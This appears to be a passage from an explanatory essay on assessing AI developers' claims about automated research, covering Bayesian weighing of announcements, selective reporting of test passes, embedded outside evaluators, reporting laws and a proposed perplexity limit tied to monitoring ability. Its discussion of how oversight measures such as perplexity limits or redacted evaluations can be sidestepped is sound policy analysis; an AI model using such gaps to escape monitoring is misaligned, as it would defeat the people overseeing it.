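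This standard of proof suits claims of achievement, where the main harm from being wrong is a misinformed public. Developers should take precautions on weaker evidence, because acting too late on a safety threshold can do more harm than acting too early. It therefore makes sense for a developer to add safeguards when it can no longer show that a model is below the threshold.

### How far an announcement should move a reader

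Under Bayes' rule, how much a piece of evidence should change belief in a claim depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. One example is the claim that a company's agents can complete most two- to three-day research tasks without help. The probabilities in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the claim is true. The company would announce it 90% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, because the company benefits from the publicity and chooses its own test. Out of 100 such cases, the claim is true in 20 and the company announces it in 18 of them. It is false in 80, and the company announces it in 32 of those. So the claim is true in 18 of the 50 cases with an announcement:

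P(true | announcement) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 36%

The announcement is evidence, since it nearly doubles the reader's belief in the claim. But the claim is still more likely to be false than true. Ten news stories that repeat the announcement shouldn't change that belief any further, because they would appear whether or not the claim was true.

Suppose an independent group tests the agents, and its test has an 80% chance of passing a system that deserves to pass and a 10% chance of passing one that doesn't.

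| What the reader learns | Belief that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| The company announces it | 36% |
| The company announces it, and the system passes an independent test | 82% |
| The company announces it, and the system fails an independent test | 11% |
| The company announces it, runs the same test up to five times and publishes only a pass | 58% |

In the bottom row, a system that should fail has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.9^5), assuming the attempts are independent. The published result looks the same as in the third row, so readers need a full count of attempts to tell the two cases apart.

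An announcement also deserves more weight if it brings the company new obligations. If stricter security requirements, such as those that come with OpenAI's "High" level, made the company only 10% likely to make the announcement if the claim were false, the announcement alone would raise the reader's belief in the claim to 69%.

The rule can't be applied to Brockman's remark in the same way. A reader has to decide what would count as AGI before estimating how likely Brockman would be to make the remark if AGI had not arrived.

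### The dispute over an enzyme

Outside experts can sometimes test a claim within days. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) explains that the agents read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test what the agents report. After 21 hours, the agents had found a pattern of repeated DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described this pattern before and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR.

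Some biologists thought this comparison exaggerated the result. One wrote in a post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. Scientists still have to establish what such an enzyme does and whether they can use it. The post was widely shared, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed it. Critics also pointed to earlier research.

The dispute involves several questions. Other scientists can search DNA databases to see whether the pattern exists, and the literature to see whether someone described it earlier. They need laboratory work to judge the pattern's importance. They would need the agents' records to find out whether Claude reached the idea independently. If the agents had read earlier research describing the pattern, the case would resemble a test in which the model had already seen the answer.

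The agents' work is still useful, since narrowing down millions of sequences can save biologists a lot of time. The critics could challenge the discovery because Anthropic had described a specific object in nature. The 26% figure, however, is about work inside the company, so outside researchers have nothing comparable to examine.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable choice. Altman supported giving evaluators access like an employee's. Such evaluators could carry out several of the checks above, including drawing tasks from internal records, counting failed runs, comparing AI ratings with their own and seeing models before release.

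It is unclear whether embedded evaluators have started work at either company. In a statement of 5 November, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish described them as part of Anthropic's commitment to slowing the frontier but gave no start date. He said the METR assessment began well before that commitment and was separate from it, so it doesn't count as the promised programme.

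METR's experience suggests that the programme's terms should set a fixed period that the company can't cut short and limit redactions to a narrow list. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and had to accept the company's redactions. In a few cases Anthropic also declined to give METR relevant information because it was too sensitive. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, but AI companies give it model access and usage credits. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has some reason to avoid offending it, and both terms would reduce that pressure.

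### Reporting and audit duties

OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track their progress toward RSI and report it publicly. Its November report could serve as a rough template. It distinguishes between research inputs, such as agent use, the research process, and improvement in models. If companies had to report all three, readers could see whether a large rise in agent use had come with better models.

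Compulsory self-reporting would stop companies from publishing only in good months, but they could still define terms in their own favour. OpenAI, for example, counts managers and infrastructure staff in its research organisation as "researchers". If two companies each use 1,000 agent-workdays a day, but one counts 200 people as researchers and the other counts 100, the second will report twice as much use per researcher. A useful law would have to fix such definitions and let somebody inspect the records.

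California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Research automation happens mainly through internal use, so the act can cover its dangers. But the act concerns harms such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't require a company to report how much of its research is done by AI.

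An audit law in Illinois, California or elsewhere covers research automation only if auditors must examine it. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety policy could ask how OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra was at "High" for self-improvement, but might have no reason to look at the intern announcement, because no safeguard depends on it.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

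In an essay of 22 November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki proposed a measure that doesn't depend on who does the research. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it predicts the tokens that actually come next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

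Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N correct tokens. Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its log-perplexity is about 0.77, and its perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

The figure for OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit they won't pass until they can monitor models better.

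Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November, in a post that Anews also describes. They want passing the first limit to depend on whether developers can monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI accepts that applying shared standards will always take some judgement. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date.

Comparing companies is the most obvious difficulty. Mint's *Explained* points out that, to be compared, models need the same test text and the same way of splitting it into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,200-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 240. If one splits the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 240, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens would give both the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested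 using bits per byte for this reason.

Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, using the same tokens, and reported a score of 0.819. Suleyman, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said this was close to the score of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But he acknowledged that access to the test text made this a special case.

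Outsiders can't verify the scores. OpenAI measured perplexity on its internal codebase, which it can't easily publish, and the models that produced the lowest scores may be unavailable outside the company. Publishing the test text would let other people repeat the measurement on models they can access, but developers could then train on the text. A trusted body could keep a test text secret and run each company's models on it, which would require the same kind of access that embedded evaluators need.

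Perplexity also misses much of what makes models capable, because it reflects pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while later training made its models far more capable. Google DeepMind researchers also say that low perplexity doesn't prove a model is accurate.

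Some text is impossible to predict, so the lowest possible log-perplexity is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. The same small drop could therefore be a modest improvement or a very large one. If the minimum were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove 21% of the avoidable error, and going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38%. If the minimum were 0.30, the figures would be 12% and 13%.

Perplexity doesn't show why a model improved, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's own explanation of why its scores improved steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. He adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

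### Why developers limit what they publish

OpenAI says it has to balance openness against security and protecting proprietary information. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing perplexity scores gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. McCandlish said Anthropic made its redactions because the causes of its speed-up are commercially sensitive and revealing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

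The roadmap argument is strongest for methods. If Anthropic had discovered a much better way to train models, publishing it could speed up every competitor and increase the risks that METR was investigating. The argument is weaker for a measured rate of progress, from which a competitor can learn that something works but not what it is. A perplexity score falls between the two, because rivals can infer from a sudden improvement roughly when a company found something worth copying.

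Securities law may also discourage disclosure. According to thezvi, Anthropic was in a quiet period until 14 December after it went public, and a newly published figure could lead investors to ask why it wasn't in the documents for the share sale. This could delay publication even if the company thought the figure was harmless. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, argues that OpenAI's publication of such scores shows they can't be very commercially sensitive, and that the public interest in knowing them outweighs that sensitivity.

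Companies can support their claims without publishing everything. They could let evaluators see the methods and publish the rate of progress, its uncertainty and the share due to AI. METR's assessment came close to this, but the redactions left the public few ways to test its reasoning. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supports the idea. A subpoena could put the full evidence before elected officials without giving competitors a technical roadmap, provided Congress kept the technical details confidential.
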